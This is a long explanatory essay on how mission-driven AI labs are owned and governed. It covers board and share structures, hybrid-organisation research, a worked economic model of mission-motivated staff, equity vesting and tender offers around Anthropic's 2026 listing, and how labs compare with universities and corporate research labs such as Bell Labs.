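# Staff, investors and mission in AI labs: how mission-driven companies are organised and governed

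## Mission-driven AI labs and the people they answer to

A mission-driven AI lab is a company that develops advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and whose founding documents or public commitments put a public purpose alongside or above profit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These labs employ researchers who joined at least partly for that purpose and could earn a good living elsewhere. They also spend far more than donors have been willing to give, above all on computing power, so they take money from investors or a parent company that expect a return.

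Staff and investors often want the same thing, since a lab without customers cannot pay for research. They disagree when, for example, a safety test would delay a product that a competitor is about to match, and the board of directors then has to answer to both. The groups also overlap because staff can own shares, so a researcher who argues for delay may be arguing against their own financial interest. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, staff could sell 10% of theirs on the first day, as Dina reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026).

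### Boards, shares and two kinds of rights

Shareholders each own part of a company. An ordinary share gives its holder a vote, part of any profit the company pays out, and part of the price if someone buys the company. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect the board, a small group that holds legal authority over the company. The board does not run the company from day to day, but it appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, such as a merger.

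A nonprofit has a board but no shareholders. It may charge for services and run a surplus, but it must use the surplus for its stated purpose. In return it gets tax advantages and considerable public goodwill. Battilana, Lee and colleagues (2012), in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, pointed out that a nonprofit cannot raise capital by selling ownership stakes, while a for-profit company can but cannot offer donors the same tax relief. Founders who want both sometimes set up two entities. Embrace, a venture with a low-cost incubator for premature babies, began as a nonprofit, ran short of ways to finance its growth, and created a for-profit company in which the nonprofit held shares and had control. OpenAI did much the same in 2019, on a far larger scale.

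A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders, but its directors must consider more than the shareholders' financial interests. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law gives directors wide discretion in how they balance these.

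An ordinary share carries both control rights and economic rights, but a company can separate them. Control rights are the powers to appoint and remove directors, approve major decisions and change the charter. Economic rights are claims on profits and sale proceeds. Anthropic has separated the two almost completely. One class of its shares belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees. That class generally elects a majority of the directors but has no economic rights. Another class, also without economic rights, gives the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. A third class, held mostly by business partners, has the same economic rights as the shares on public sale but almost no votes, so a partner with a very large stake may have no say in who runs the company.

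The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, both controls OpenAI and has a financial stake in it. Its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Where trustees have control but no stake, they gain nothing from a rising share price, but they also lose nothing by staying passive. A foundation with a huge stake can spend it on the mission, but its capacity to do good then grows with the company's value, which gives its directors a respectable reason to favour growth.

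### The labs and their legal forms

- OpenAI: Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit, which added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since a restructuring in October 2025 the commercial company has been a PBC under the foundation's control. In June 2026 it made a confidential filing for a possible stock market listing, with no decision on timing, as Wehner reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026).
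- DeepMind: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 as an ordinary private company. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its own Brain research team in 2023 to form Google DeepMind.
- Anthropic: Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded it in 2021 as a PBC. It joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).
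- xAI: Elon Musk founded it in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of the PBC. It had dropped the status by May 2024. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026.
- Safe Superintelligence: Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024 as an ordinary for-profit company.
- Thinking Machines Lab: Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched it in February 2025 as a PBC.

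A lab's legal form is a poor guide to how much weight its founder puts on its mission. Safe Superintelligence has about the narrowest stated aim of the six labs and the plainest corporate form, and xAI dropped its special legal status after little more than a year.

### Hybrids, logics and drift

Long before AI labs existed, organisation theorists were studying companies of this kind as hybrid organisations, which combine two models with different goals and standards, such as a charity and a business. Each model has an institutional logic, the shared rules in a field about what counts as good work and legitimate authority. Scientists value findings that other researchers can check, and their authority comes from their standing among peers. In commerce, good work is a product that people pay for, and authority runs from the owners down through managers. A scientist and a sales director can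 therefore both follow the rules of their own fields and still be unable to agree.

The conflict between mission and finances usually surfaces in an ordinary decision. Battilana (2018), in *Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals*, describes Avante, a Brazilian lender to small businesses, when more borrowers defaulted than it had expected. Avante could raise interest rates, which would protect its finances at the expense of the people it existed to help, or hold rates and absorb the loss. It held them, and profitability recovered when new mobile technology arrived some months later. The same decision might have looked reckless if the technology had been late.

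Mission drift is a gradual shift of an organisation's actual goals away from its stated purpose. In microfinance, which provides small loans to poor people, a rise in the average loan size is a common warning sign, because it suggests that the lender has moved to richer clients. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh*, instead define drift as a break that outsiders perceive between what an organisation does and what they think it stands for. They add that such a break can be useful, since an organisation that never departs from its original image may fail to respond when its surroundings change. Both points make drift hard to diagnose in an AI lab. If a lab stops publishing its methods, outsiders cannot tell from that alone whether it did so because the methods had become dangerous or because competitors were reading them.

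The difficulty of measuring social performance makes this worse. Battilana notes that financial performance has standard indicators that allow comparison across an industry, while social performance mostly does not. Measurement is especially hard for AI labs because their purposes are unusually vague. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 incorporation document promised AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions replaced this with "the long term benefit of humanity". It is hard to name a product launch that either wording would clearly rule out.

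### Two Bolivian lenders

The best-known study of how hybrids hold together, *Building sustainable hybrid organizations* (Battilana and Dorado, 2010), compares two pioneers of commercial microfinance in Bolivia. The older one, Banco Solidario (BancoSol), began in 1992, when a nonprofit that could not keep up with demand for loans spun off its lending into a regulated commercial organisation. BancoSol needed people who understood poverty and people who understood banking, so it hired both. Its first chief executive spoke of "converting social workers into bankers and bankers into social workers", but the conversion failed. According to Battilana, Lee and colleagues, the two groups came to resent each other and fought so constantly that the organisation could hardly operate.

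Caja Los Andes started three years later, aware of BancoSol's troubles. It hired university graduates with almost no work experience and trained them as loan officers. It tied their pay to the number and quality of their loans, and its managers intended the quality criteria to protect the social mission. Growth was slower at first because everyone had to learn the job, but the arrangement held up better, and BancoSol eventually moved towards it.

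The evidence is suggestive but thin for the usual lesson that hiring and training decide whether the members of a hybrid come to share one identity or split into camps. It comes from two organisations, and the second had the advantage of watching the first. Battilana and Dorado themselves concluded that hiring and training can reduce the tension between logics only up to a point. BancoSol also recovered from its early strife. Caballero, Melgarejo and Ogliastri (2016), in *Banco Solidario S.A*, describe how a chief executive who took over in April 2000 made it, within five years, the top Latin American bank specialising in services to very small businesses. Pinz (2024), in *Organizing logic multiplicity in hybrid organizations*, studied seven Peruvian and seven Bolivian microfinance nonprofits and points to organisational culture more broadly as a main source of stability.

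An AI lab would struggle to copy Los Andes's approach to hiring, and its starting point is much closer to BancoSol's. A bank can train a graduate as a loan officer fairly quickly, but leading AI researchers usually arrive after years in universities or other companies, with firm views about publication, credit and who may tell them what to work on.

### Ten years at Digital Divide Data

*Bowing Before Dual Gods* (Smith and Besharov, 2017) examines how a hybrid lasts once it has survived its first quarrels. Smith and Besharov followed Digital Divide Data, which Jeremy Hockenstein and four friends founded in 2001. It hired disadvantaged Cambodians, and later Laotians, to do data entry for paying clients, supported their education and helped them move on to better jobs. The study draws on 34 interviews, the researchers' own observation of board meetings and more than 3,000 internal documents.

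For the first three years the social side dominated. Managers gave priority to orphans, disabled people and women who had escaped sex trafficking, whatever their skills. Early applicants typed about eight words a minute, and one manager remembered many late nights redoing their work. In October 2004, a new board member with long business experience read the accounts and told the others that the organisation would run out of cash in less than three months.

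The leaders changed course in March 2005, when they agreed at a board discussion that the main goal was a sustainable business that provided opportunities for disadvantaged people. They set separate targets for the business and social missions, split the financial statements to show what the social work cost, and assigned one director to monitor the social figures full-time. When they reviewed the results in 2008, the business covered its operating costs and employed nearly 500 people, but the organisation had made little progress in spreading its model. Board members pressed for wider social impact, and the organisation then began planning an office in Kenya.

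Smith and Besharov credit two stable features for the organisation's survival as a hybrid. The first is guardrails, meaning the formal structures, experienced people and outside relationships that support each mission and provide a warning when practice leans too far towards the other. The warning came from a board member who could read a balance sheet in 2004 and from a list of targets in 2008. The second is paradoxical frames, meaning leaders' habit of treating the two missions as both conflicting and interdependent. People who cared about only one mission left. In 2005 the organisation asked its general manager in Phnom Penh to resign after he repeatedly put efficiency ahead of staff development.

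On this account, a healthy hybrid organisation swings between its mission and its commercial goals rather than staying at a steady midpoint, and something corrects each swing sooner than the last. This suggests a practical way to assess an AI lab, which is to check who has the power to stop a swing and whether they have ever used it.

There are reasons to be cautious about the Digital Divide Data case. One of the two researchers was a friend of the founder, and the case is a success story. *Failure of hybrid organizations* (Siwale, 2021) examines a microfinance organisation that adapted in ways consistent with successful hybrids and, in doing so, helped cause its own failure. More important for AI, Digital Divide Data was a nonprofit with about $2 million in revenue in 2010. The board member who warned about cash had no claim on the profits, whereas the people who press an AI lab for revenue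 often do, and the sums involved are in the billions.

The board may also be a weak safeguard for the mission. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and soon had to take him back. Writing about OpenAI afterwards in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Battilana, Pache and Lemmel-Hay argue that a hybrid's board needs members from both the social and the commercial side, but they also found that such boards often split into factions along that line. They recommend a chair who conveys each side's arguments to the other. Pierre Choux did this at IDEES, a French social enterprise in temporary work, by meeting members one at a time between board meetings. This is sensible, but it makes the mission depend heavily on one person's tact.

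A more basic objection is that the label explains nothing because every organisation is a hybrid to some extent. A hospital combines medicine with administration, and a newspaper combines reporting with advertising sales. Battilana concedes that multiple goals are normal in organisations, and that cooperatives, hospitals and universities have mixed different purposes for centuries. In her view, a hybrid of business and social mission is unusual because people take its two goals to be so far apart, with laws, funders and careers all sorted into for-profit and nonprofit. Hybridity is therefore a matter of degree. A microfinance lender can at least hope that each sound loan serves both of its goals, but AI labs are a more extreme case because they make money by selling a technology that, by their own account, could do great harm.

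### How a lab differs from a department and a large firm

AI labs borrow from two older models that most of their staff know first-hand. The table describes a typical version of each, though individual organisations vary.

| | University department | Large firm | Mission-driven lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who funds it | The university, plus grants that researchers win themselves | Customers, shareholders and lenders | Investors or a parent company, and increasingly customers |
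| Who chooses the work | Mostly individual professors, within what funders will pay for | Managers, through budgets and targets | Leaders set the direction and share out computing power; researchers have some room within that |
| Who can dismiss the head | A dean or other university leader | The board, which shareholders elect | The board, whose majority a foundation or trust may choose; at DeepMind, the parent company |
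| What staff can take when they leave | Their reputation, their research programme and often their grants | Skills, contacts and any shares they fully own | Skills, reputation and any shares they fully own, but no models, code or computing power |

Staff, in the bottom row, have more power in a lab than their position suggests. Researchers who leave can't take the lab's computers or trained models, but they take much of the knowledge of how to build the next model, and a rival may be glad to give them computers to work with. Although no charter gives staff the right to dismiss anyone, if enough of them leave at once, the board will be left with a company that can no longer do its work.

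## Why staff join and stay: mission, pay and shares

Staff can ruin a lab by leaving together, so the lab has to keep giving them reasons to stay. Pay is one reason, and the work itself can be another. A researcher who thinks that advanced AI is dangerous, and that one lab is handling it better than the others, will value working there, so a rival would have to offer more money to hire them.

Economists call people who care about their employer's mission motivated agents. *Competition and incentives with motivated agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) presents a well-known model of how employers pay them, developed with schools, public services and nonprofits in mind. The model explains why a purpose is valuable even to an employer that cares only about profit, and why abandoning it is expensive.

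### A model of motivated staff

An employer hires a worker for a project that may succeed or fail. Harder work makes success more likely, but the employer cannot observe effort, so it pays a bonus for success. It cannot fine the worker for failure. A worker who shares the employer's purpose has a second reason to want the project to succeed and will put in some effort even without a bonus, so the employer can offer a smaller bonus and still get more effort.

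This example uses invented numbers. A successful project brings a lab $200,000. To reach a chance of success p, the researcher puts in effort that feels as bad as losing $100,000 × p², which is $25,000 for a 50% chance and $49,000 for a 70% chance. Let b be the bonus for success and m the value the researcher places on success for its own sake, both in thousands of dollars. The researcher picks the p that maximises p(b + m) − 100p², which is p = (b + m)/200. The lab knows this and picks the b that maximises p(200 − b), which is b = (200 − m)/2. Base salary is the same throughout, so the example leaves it out.

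| Situation | Value of success to the researcher (m) | Bonus (b) | Chance of success (p) | Lab's expected gain after the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher is indifferent to the purpose | $0 | $100,000 | 50% | $50,000 |
| Researcher shares the purpose | $80,000 | $60,000 | 70% | $98,000 |
| Lab changes its purpose and keeps the bonus | $0 | $60,000 | 30% | $42,000 |
| Lab changes its purpose and matches a rival that kept the old one | $0 | $140,000 | 70% | $42,000 |

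A shared purpose nearly doubles the lab's gain. The researcher is also $24,000 better off after counting the effort, but the lab gains twice that. Investors therefore have a financial reason to want a mission that staff believe in.

In the last two rows, the lab changes direction and the researcher stops caring whether its projects succeed. The same bonus now motivates much less effort. If a rival still pursues the lab's old purpose and offers the lab's old terms, the lab must pay $140,000 to make staying equally attractive, well above what it would pay someone who had never cared about its projects.

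When workers can choose among several employers, they tend to end up with the one whose purpose they share, because that match creates a larger surplus for the two to divide. Besley and Ghatak also see a drawback in this sorting, because an organisation full of people who joined for one purpose will resist changes to it, even beneficial ones.

The model fits an AI lab imperfectly. Besley and Ghatak's worker wants the project to succeed, whereas a safety researcher may think a long delay is the best outcome for a particular project. A bonus for success, or a share price that rises with each release, then works against the purpose. The third row also assumes that the researcher notices the change. Because mission drift is hard to diagnose, staff may keep working for the old pay after the lab has partly given up its purpose. Someone who has spent five years at a lab may also have come to agree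 with whatever it now does, in which case the change of purpose would cost the lab less than the table suggests.

### What scientists give up for the work they want

If people accept less money for work they value, the discount should be visible in their job offers. In a 2004 study, the economist Scott Stern collected the offers that postdoctoral biologists had received before they took a job. Many had received several, so Stern could compare different offers to the same person. Comparing salaries between firms that let scientists publish and firms that do not would be a poor test, because the strongest candidates tend to get both more money and more freedom.

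When Stern compared job offers made to the same person, more scientific freedom went with lower pay. Jobs that allowed publication paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less. The gap remained when Stern left out university jobs, so it can't be explained just by universities paying badly and letting people publish. But the result depended heavily on comparing offers to the same person.

Stern's sample was small and came from one field, and the key comparison covered only people with more than one offer. Freedom to publish is also different from a social mission. A scientist who publishes builds a reputation that other employers will pay for later, so accepting lower pay may be partly a career investment. A researcher who takes a pay cut to work on AI safety inside a secretive lab gets much less of that career benefit.

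### What rivals have offered AI researchers

In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told colleagues that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people could expect anything on that scale. Each had a reason to distort the figure, but neither denied that Meta was offering some researchers very large sums to move. Dario Amodei said that summer that Anthropic would not raise individual salaries to match, and that many of its staff had turned Meta down.

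It is hard to tell whether these refusals are Stern's discount on an enormous scale or good investments. In March 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the company was arranging a sale of staff shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion. A funding round that Anthropic (2026) announced in May valued it at $965 billion, and its listing price in November implied about $1.1 trillion. The share price rose less than the valuation because Anthropic issued new shares. Even so, a researcher with a large stake who refused Meta in 2025 may well have ended up richer as a result.

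Retention figures are open to the same doubt. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public data, reported in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse. These are one investor's estimates, based on profiles that people write about themselves. Anthropic was also much smaller than DeepMind and growing fast, so it had many vacancies and few people to lose.

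DeepMind's retention rate of 78% is nearly the same as Anthropic's, although its staff receive shares in Google's parent company rather than in a rising start-up. They can sell these shares on the open market once they own them, and the price depends on much besides DeepMind. This is evidence against the idea that shares in a rising start-up explain retention. However, non-compete clauses, which bar some DeepMind staff from working for a rival for months after leaving, may partly explain why they stay.

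High pay can also weaken this sorting by commitment to the mission. While a lab is small and might fail, most applicants care about what it does. Once its shares are very valuable, people who care mainly about money apply too, and they have good reason to learn to talk about the mission. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic worries about staff putting money over mission. It also described job candidates who pay more than $4,000 for private interview coaching. Aline Lerner, who founded a company that sells such preparation, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars is sensible if "your salary goes up by $200,000". When a candidate gives a polished answer about AI safety, the interviewer has little way of knowing whether that candidate cares mainly about the mission or the money.

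### From a grant to money in the bank

Many lab employees' shares are worth far more than their salaries, but are slow to turn into cash. A hypothetical researcher with a $400,000 salary might join a private lab two years before it lists at $83 a share, the price at which Anthropic sold its shares in November 2026.

The researcher gets a grant of 100,000 shares on joining. The grant may be options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price the lab fixes at the start, or restricted stock units, which turn into shares without payment. Either way, the shares vest, meaning they become the researcher's own, as the researcher continues to work at the lab. On a common four-year schedule, nothing vests until the end of the first year, when a quarter does, and the rest vests in regular instalments after that.

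After two years the researcher owns 50,000 shares and would forfeit the other 50,000 by resigning. At $83 a share, resigning would cost $4.15 million, or a little over $2 million for each remaining year, which is five times the salary. The loss grows as the company does better. People who resign normally keep their vested shares, although OpenAI's exit agreements put even those at risk until 2024.

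Staff who own shares in a private company cannot easily turn them into cash. The shares have no public market, the company usually restricts private sales, and staff may owe tax before they receive any money. To let staff sell, the company can hold a tender offer, in which it arranges a sale at a set price, finds the buyers, and decides who may sell and how much. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, reported in June that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14 billion, and quoted a description of tenders as "just a release valve for liquidity".

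For several years OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary paid staff partly in profit participation units rather than ordinary shares. These units were contractual claims on a share of the subsidiary's future profits, and they gave staff no power over the board, which was still the nonprofit's. OpenAI had no profits to distribute, so in practice a unit was worth whatever a buyer would pay for it at the next tender. Even an employee whose units were worth millions on paper depended entirely on management to arrange the sale. The October 2025 restructuring replaced the units with ordinary stock.

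OpenAI's tenders grew from $1.5 billion in 2024 to $6.6 billion in October 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion, and about $7 billion in August 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (金融界, 2026). Outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank bought shares in the earlier sales, but in August 2026 OpenAI bought them itself from current and former staff. *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (Rahmoune, 2026) also reports this purchase.

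The change of buyer matters for relations between staff and investors. When Thrive or SoftBank buys an employee's shares, the lab's bank balance stays the same, but when the lab buys them, it spends funds that also pay for research and computing power. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, so it could afford the purchase. Javier Avalos, who runs the private-market data company Caplight, told the site's source that many OpenAI staff had held fully vested shares for some time, and that a company at this stage is under pressure to let them sell.

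Staff do not always want to sell their shares. In Anthropic's sale earlier in 2026, they sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors were reportedly ready to buy. 金融界 says one possible reason is that some employees expected a better price after a listing. If so, they were right, because the valuation roughly tripled between February and November. OpenAI's valuation rose by 70% between its last two tenders, so employees who kept their shares probably gained too, even after allowing for new shares. Staff who wait may believe in the mission, but a well-informed investor would also wait.

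### What the listing changed at Anthropic

After a public listing, shareholders can sell their shares on a stock exchange and no longer need the company to find them a buyer. Anthropic's shares began trading on 18 November 2026. The company completed the sale two days later, after the banks running it used their option to buy another 147 million shares. That brought the total to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion.

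About 5,300 Anthropic employees reportedly held shares worth a combined $232 billion, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That averages nearly $44 million each, but the average is a poor guide to individual holdings, since someone who joined in 2021 could easily hold a hundred times as much as someone who joined in 2026. At the listing price, their combined stake is about a fifth of the company, which makes staff collectively among its largest owners.

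Most staff could not sell much at once. When a company lists, existing shareholders usually agree to a lock-up, a period during which they may not sell. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* described an earlier plan to let some holders sell in the offering itself while locking up others for longer than usual. In the end, staff could sell a tenth of their holdings on the first day. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the total at no more than 315 million shares, including those held by former staff, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders. Further batches, from investors as well as staff, can be sold from 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. The largest batch, of 1.7 billion shares, can be sold from the second full trading day after Anthropic publishes its annual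 results.

The invented researcher's 50,000 vested shares were worth $5.6 million at the first trade, at $111.50, and $4.4 million at Friday's close, at $88.30. The researcher could have sold 5,000 of them on the first day but had to hold the rest, which lost more than $1 million in three days, or nearly three years' salary. In a private company, the same fall might have gone unnoticed until the next funding round.

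Suppose Anthropic postpones a model for safety reasons and the share price falls by 10% (again an invented figure). The researcher loses more than $880,000 on all 100,000 shares, vested and unvested. An outside investor with 100,000 shares loses the same amount but probably owns many other things, which the researcher probably does not. By this measure, a typical employee is more exposed to a delay than a typical shareholder. Employees are most exposed during the lock-up, when they cannot sell and the largest release of shares comes just after the company reports its results.

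One employee's opinion rarely moves a share price, so speaking up is less risky than the calculation implies. A junior researcher who argues for a delay will probably lose nothing by it. The people influential enough to cause a delay are mostly senior, and they tend to have the largest stakes.

The listing also gave staff a separate class of shares, Class E, which tender offers never did. According to Anthropic, these shares carry votes on certain limited matters and no economic rights. Co-founders do not receive them. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the AI industry, reads the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

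### Four things that loyalty can mean

Outsiders tend to call it loyalty when staff refuse a rival's money or stand by a lab in a crisis. That loyalty can include several attachments, which normally lead staff to the same decision and conflict only when something forces a choice between them. A lab's board needs to know before then which attachment it is relying on.

| Loyalty to | When the person would leave | Behaviour that would give it away |
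|---|---|---|
| The purpose | The lab gives up its aims, even if pay and leadership stay the same | Resigns at a financial loss and works on the same problem elsewhere |
| Colleagues | The team breaks up | Moves with the same group between employers with different aims |
| A leader | The leader goes | Follows the leader to a new company, whatever its aims or legal form |
| The value of shares | The shares have vested, or the price has stopped rising | Times a departure to vesting dates, and objects less to risky releases as the stake grows |

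Anthropic's founding is poor evidence for any single row because purpose, colleagues and leader all favoured leaving OpenAI. The founders shared a view of AI safety, had worked together for years, and left with Dario Amodei, who became chief executive. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft. A tender offer that would have made many of them rich was pending at the time, so the letter fits at least three of the rows.

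Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai worked together at Google DeepMind in Zurich, went to OpenAI at the end of 2024 to open an office there, and left together for Meta about six months later. They stayed together across three employers with different structures and public aims, which suggests that the team mattered more to them than any lab's mission did. Beyer publicly denied that they had received $100 million bonuses, though Meta presumably paid them well.

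People who join a company to follow its leader may not stay long. Several OpenAI researchers joined Mira Murati at Thinking Machines Lab. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta in October 2025, and two more, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

The clearest recent case of loyalty to a purpose is the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* recounts that the researcher quit in the autumn of 2026, about two months before the listing, with a public warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives". According to The State of AI, an industry newsletter site, Coxon had joined earlier that year because of the company's reputation for safety, and still described its safety work as sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead. Someone who cared mostly about money would have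 stayed, because on a common vesting schedule an employee who leaves within the first year gets no shares.

Semafor also mentions a colleague who put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Many people with such views still work at the labs. Some think they can do more good inside than outside, while others may have a large share grant that has not vested, and outsiders can't tell the two groups apart. Staying is therefore much weaker evidence of an employee's motives than leaving. Employees themselves may not be certain which reason keeps them there.

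On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* what sudden wealth would do to the company. Vesting dates are a better test of whether staff stay for the money than lock-up dates. A person who resigns the day before a lock-up ends normally keeps the vested shares and can sell them later, so the lock-up is no reason to stay in the job, but unvested shares are. If staff have been staying for the money, resignations should bunch around vesting dates. A wave of resignations after a lock-up ends would mean that people who already wanted to leave can now afford to. Where they go would also be informative, because a researcher who gives up a fortune in unvested shares to join a safety nonprofit shows a different loyalty from one who joins a rival that offers to replace those shares.

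### Whether ownership makes staff independent

One view of staff ownership is that it gives employees an independent voice. A researcher with $10 million does not need the job or a good reference, and so can more easily tell a chief executive that a model is unsafe. Anthropic's staff own about a fifth of the company, which makes them harder to ignore than ordinary employees, and their Class E shares give them a vote with no price attached. Some of the money will probably fund outside organisations that scrutinise the labs. Anthropic's founders, for instance, have pledged to give away most of their wealth.

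The other view is that shares turn staff into investors. When nearly all of an employee's savings are in one company, each successful release makes the employee richer and each delay or scandal makes them poorer. Arguments for going ahead then start to look a little stronger than they are, even to honest employees. Planning to give the shares away only partly protects against this, because the employee, like the OpenAI Foundation, still wants them to be worth more so that there is more to give.

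The two views describe people at different stages. Employees find it easier to resign once they have taken money out, and harder while they still have unvested shares to forfeit. Two colleagues with equal holdings on paper can therefore be in opposite positions if one has vested everything and sold half, while the other has three years of vesting left. Tender offers make staff more independent by letting them sell shares, which is a reason for anyone who cares about the mission to welcome them, even though they look like plain enrichment. The company can undo this effect by making large new grants each year, so that employees always have unvested shares to lose.

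Staff motives and incentives also depend on when people joined. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2021 took shares in an unproven company with no product, and probably had other reasons for joining. Those shares have had time to vest. Someone who joined in the summer of 2026 knew that investors had just valued the company at nearly a trillion dollars, has vested little or nothing, and needs the share price to hold up for four more years. Early staff are therefore in the best financial position to object or to retire.

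## Who chooses the research in a university department, a large firm and an AI lab

Researchers who take a job for the work itself care a lot about who chooses that work. AI labs offer them some of the freedom a professor has, but the labs' leaders control the computers that nearly every project needs.

### How universities leave the choice to professors

In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described four norms of science. Scientists should judge a claim by its evidence, regardless of who makes it. They should share their findings and accept their peers' recognition as the reward. They should put knowledge before private gain. They should also doubt every claim until it has survived testing, a norm Merton called organised scepticism. Under these norms nobody has the job of assigning topics. Scientists look for problems that their peers will think worth solving, because their peers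 give the credit.

Scientists don't always follow Merton's norms. Ian Mitroff interviewed scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks and found in 1974 that many of them defended secrecy and a stubborn attachment to one's own theory as useful to science. The norms are probably a better guide to what scientists can criticise each other for than to how they behave.

In 1979 the management theorist Henry Mintzberg explained why a university can run with so little direction from above. He called universities and hospitals professional bureaucracies, meaning organisations in which highly trained staff do the main work and largely control it themselves. Factories coordinate workers by standardising their tasks, whereas hospitals rely on training that staff completed before they arrived, so a surgeon and an anaesthetist can operate together almost without speaking. A dean cannot judge research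 in forty fields and mostly looks after budgets, buildings and disputes. Mintzberg also saw that this autonomy makes it hard to deal with incompetent professionals or to get specialists to work together on something new.

Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, had described the same looseness in 1976. In a loosely coupled system, the parts respond to one another but stay separate, so trouble in one part reaches the others slowly or not at all. If a chemistry group spends ten years on a mistaken idea, the history department is hardly affected. A university can therefore back many incompatible ideas at once, but it cannot move everyone onto one urgent problem. Training a large AI model needs much tighter coupling, because hundreds of people contribute to one product and a single group's error can spoil it.

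Tenure protects a professor's freedom to choose what to research. After a probation of several years, the university can dismiss a professor only for serious cause, so an unfashionable project does not put the job at risk. Peer review limits that freedom, because other specialists judge papers before journals print them and grant applications before funders pay. A biologist who needs a laboratory has to satisfy the grant reviewers, while a mathematician who needs only time can ignore them.

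### Bell Labs and the retreat of corporate science

Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system. In 1945 its managers set up a group in solid-state physics, partly because they hoped to replace the fragile vacuum tubes and slow mechanical switches in the network. Two years later John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first transistor there. They chose their own experiments, in a field AT&T had chosen because it needed better components. The company kept the invention secret for about six months while its lawyers prepared patents, and then the researchers published.

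A university would have struggled to do the same work, because a dean could not assign researchers from different fields to one problem as a manager could. Arora and Belenzon (2023) stress in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* that the transistor needed metallurgists and chemists as well as physicists. Henry Theurer, a Bell metallurgist, later found ways to process germanium crystals until impurities fell to as little as one part in 10 billion. Some of this skill came from the firm's wartime manufacture of radar parts.

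AT&T could also wait longer for results, because its budget came from telephone bills and it had little to fear from competitors. Arora and Belenzon point out that many of the great corporate labs belonged to large firms with few rivals, so other companies could not profit much from their discoveries. In the 1960s DuPont's scientists published more papers in the leading American chemistry journal than scientists at MIT and Caltech combined.

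That period has largely ended. Research, as opposed to product development, fell from about 30% of American business spending on research and development in 1985 to under 20% in 2015. DuPont's scientists published 749 papers in 1994 and 245 in 2015, while its yearly patents more than doubled between 1994 and 2012. Arora and Belenzon offer two explanations. One is that a company's science increasingly helped its rivals, whose patents came to cite the company's papers much faster than its own patents did. The other is that the US government awarded fewer noncompetitive contracts, which had guaranteed a buyer for the results of risky research.

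Patent citations are a rough measure of who gains from a discovery, and research's falling share may partly reflect faster growth in development. Still, large firms' withdrawal from research seems to have had consequences. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem*, found that patents draw less on novel science than they used to, and that this decline is correlated with the firms' withdrawal. Some other change could have caused both.

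Arora and Belenzon name AI as a field where corporate research still flourishes. Google, with its large profits from search advertising, looks a little like the old AT&T. OpenAI and Anthropic have much of Bell Labs' ambition but face several strong competitors, so a published discovery may help a rival within months. This evidence suggests they would either do less basic research or keep more of it secret.

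### When it pays to direct the researcher

In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) use a simple model to explain why some research belongs in universities and some in firms. A university promises researchers that they can choose their own projects, so it can hire them for less. A firm keeps the right to direct their work and has to pay them more to make up for the lost freedom.

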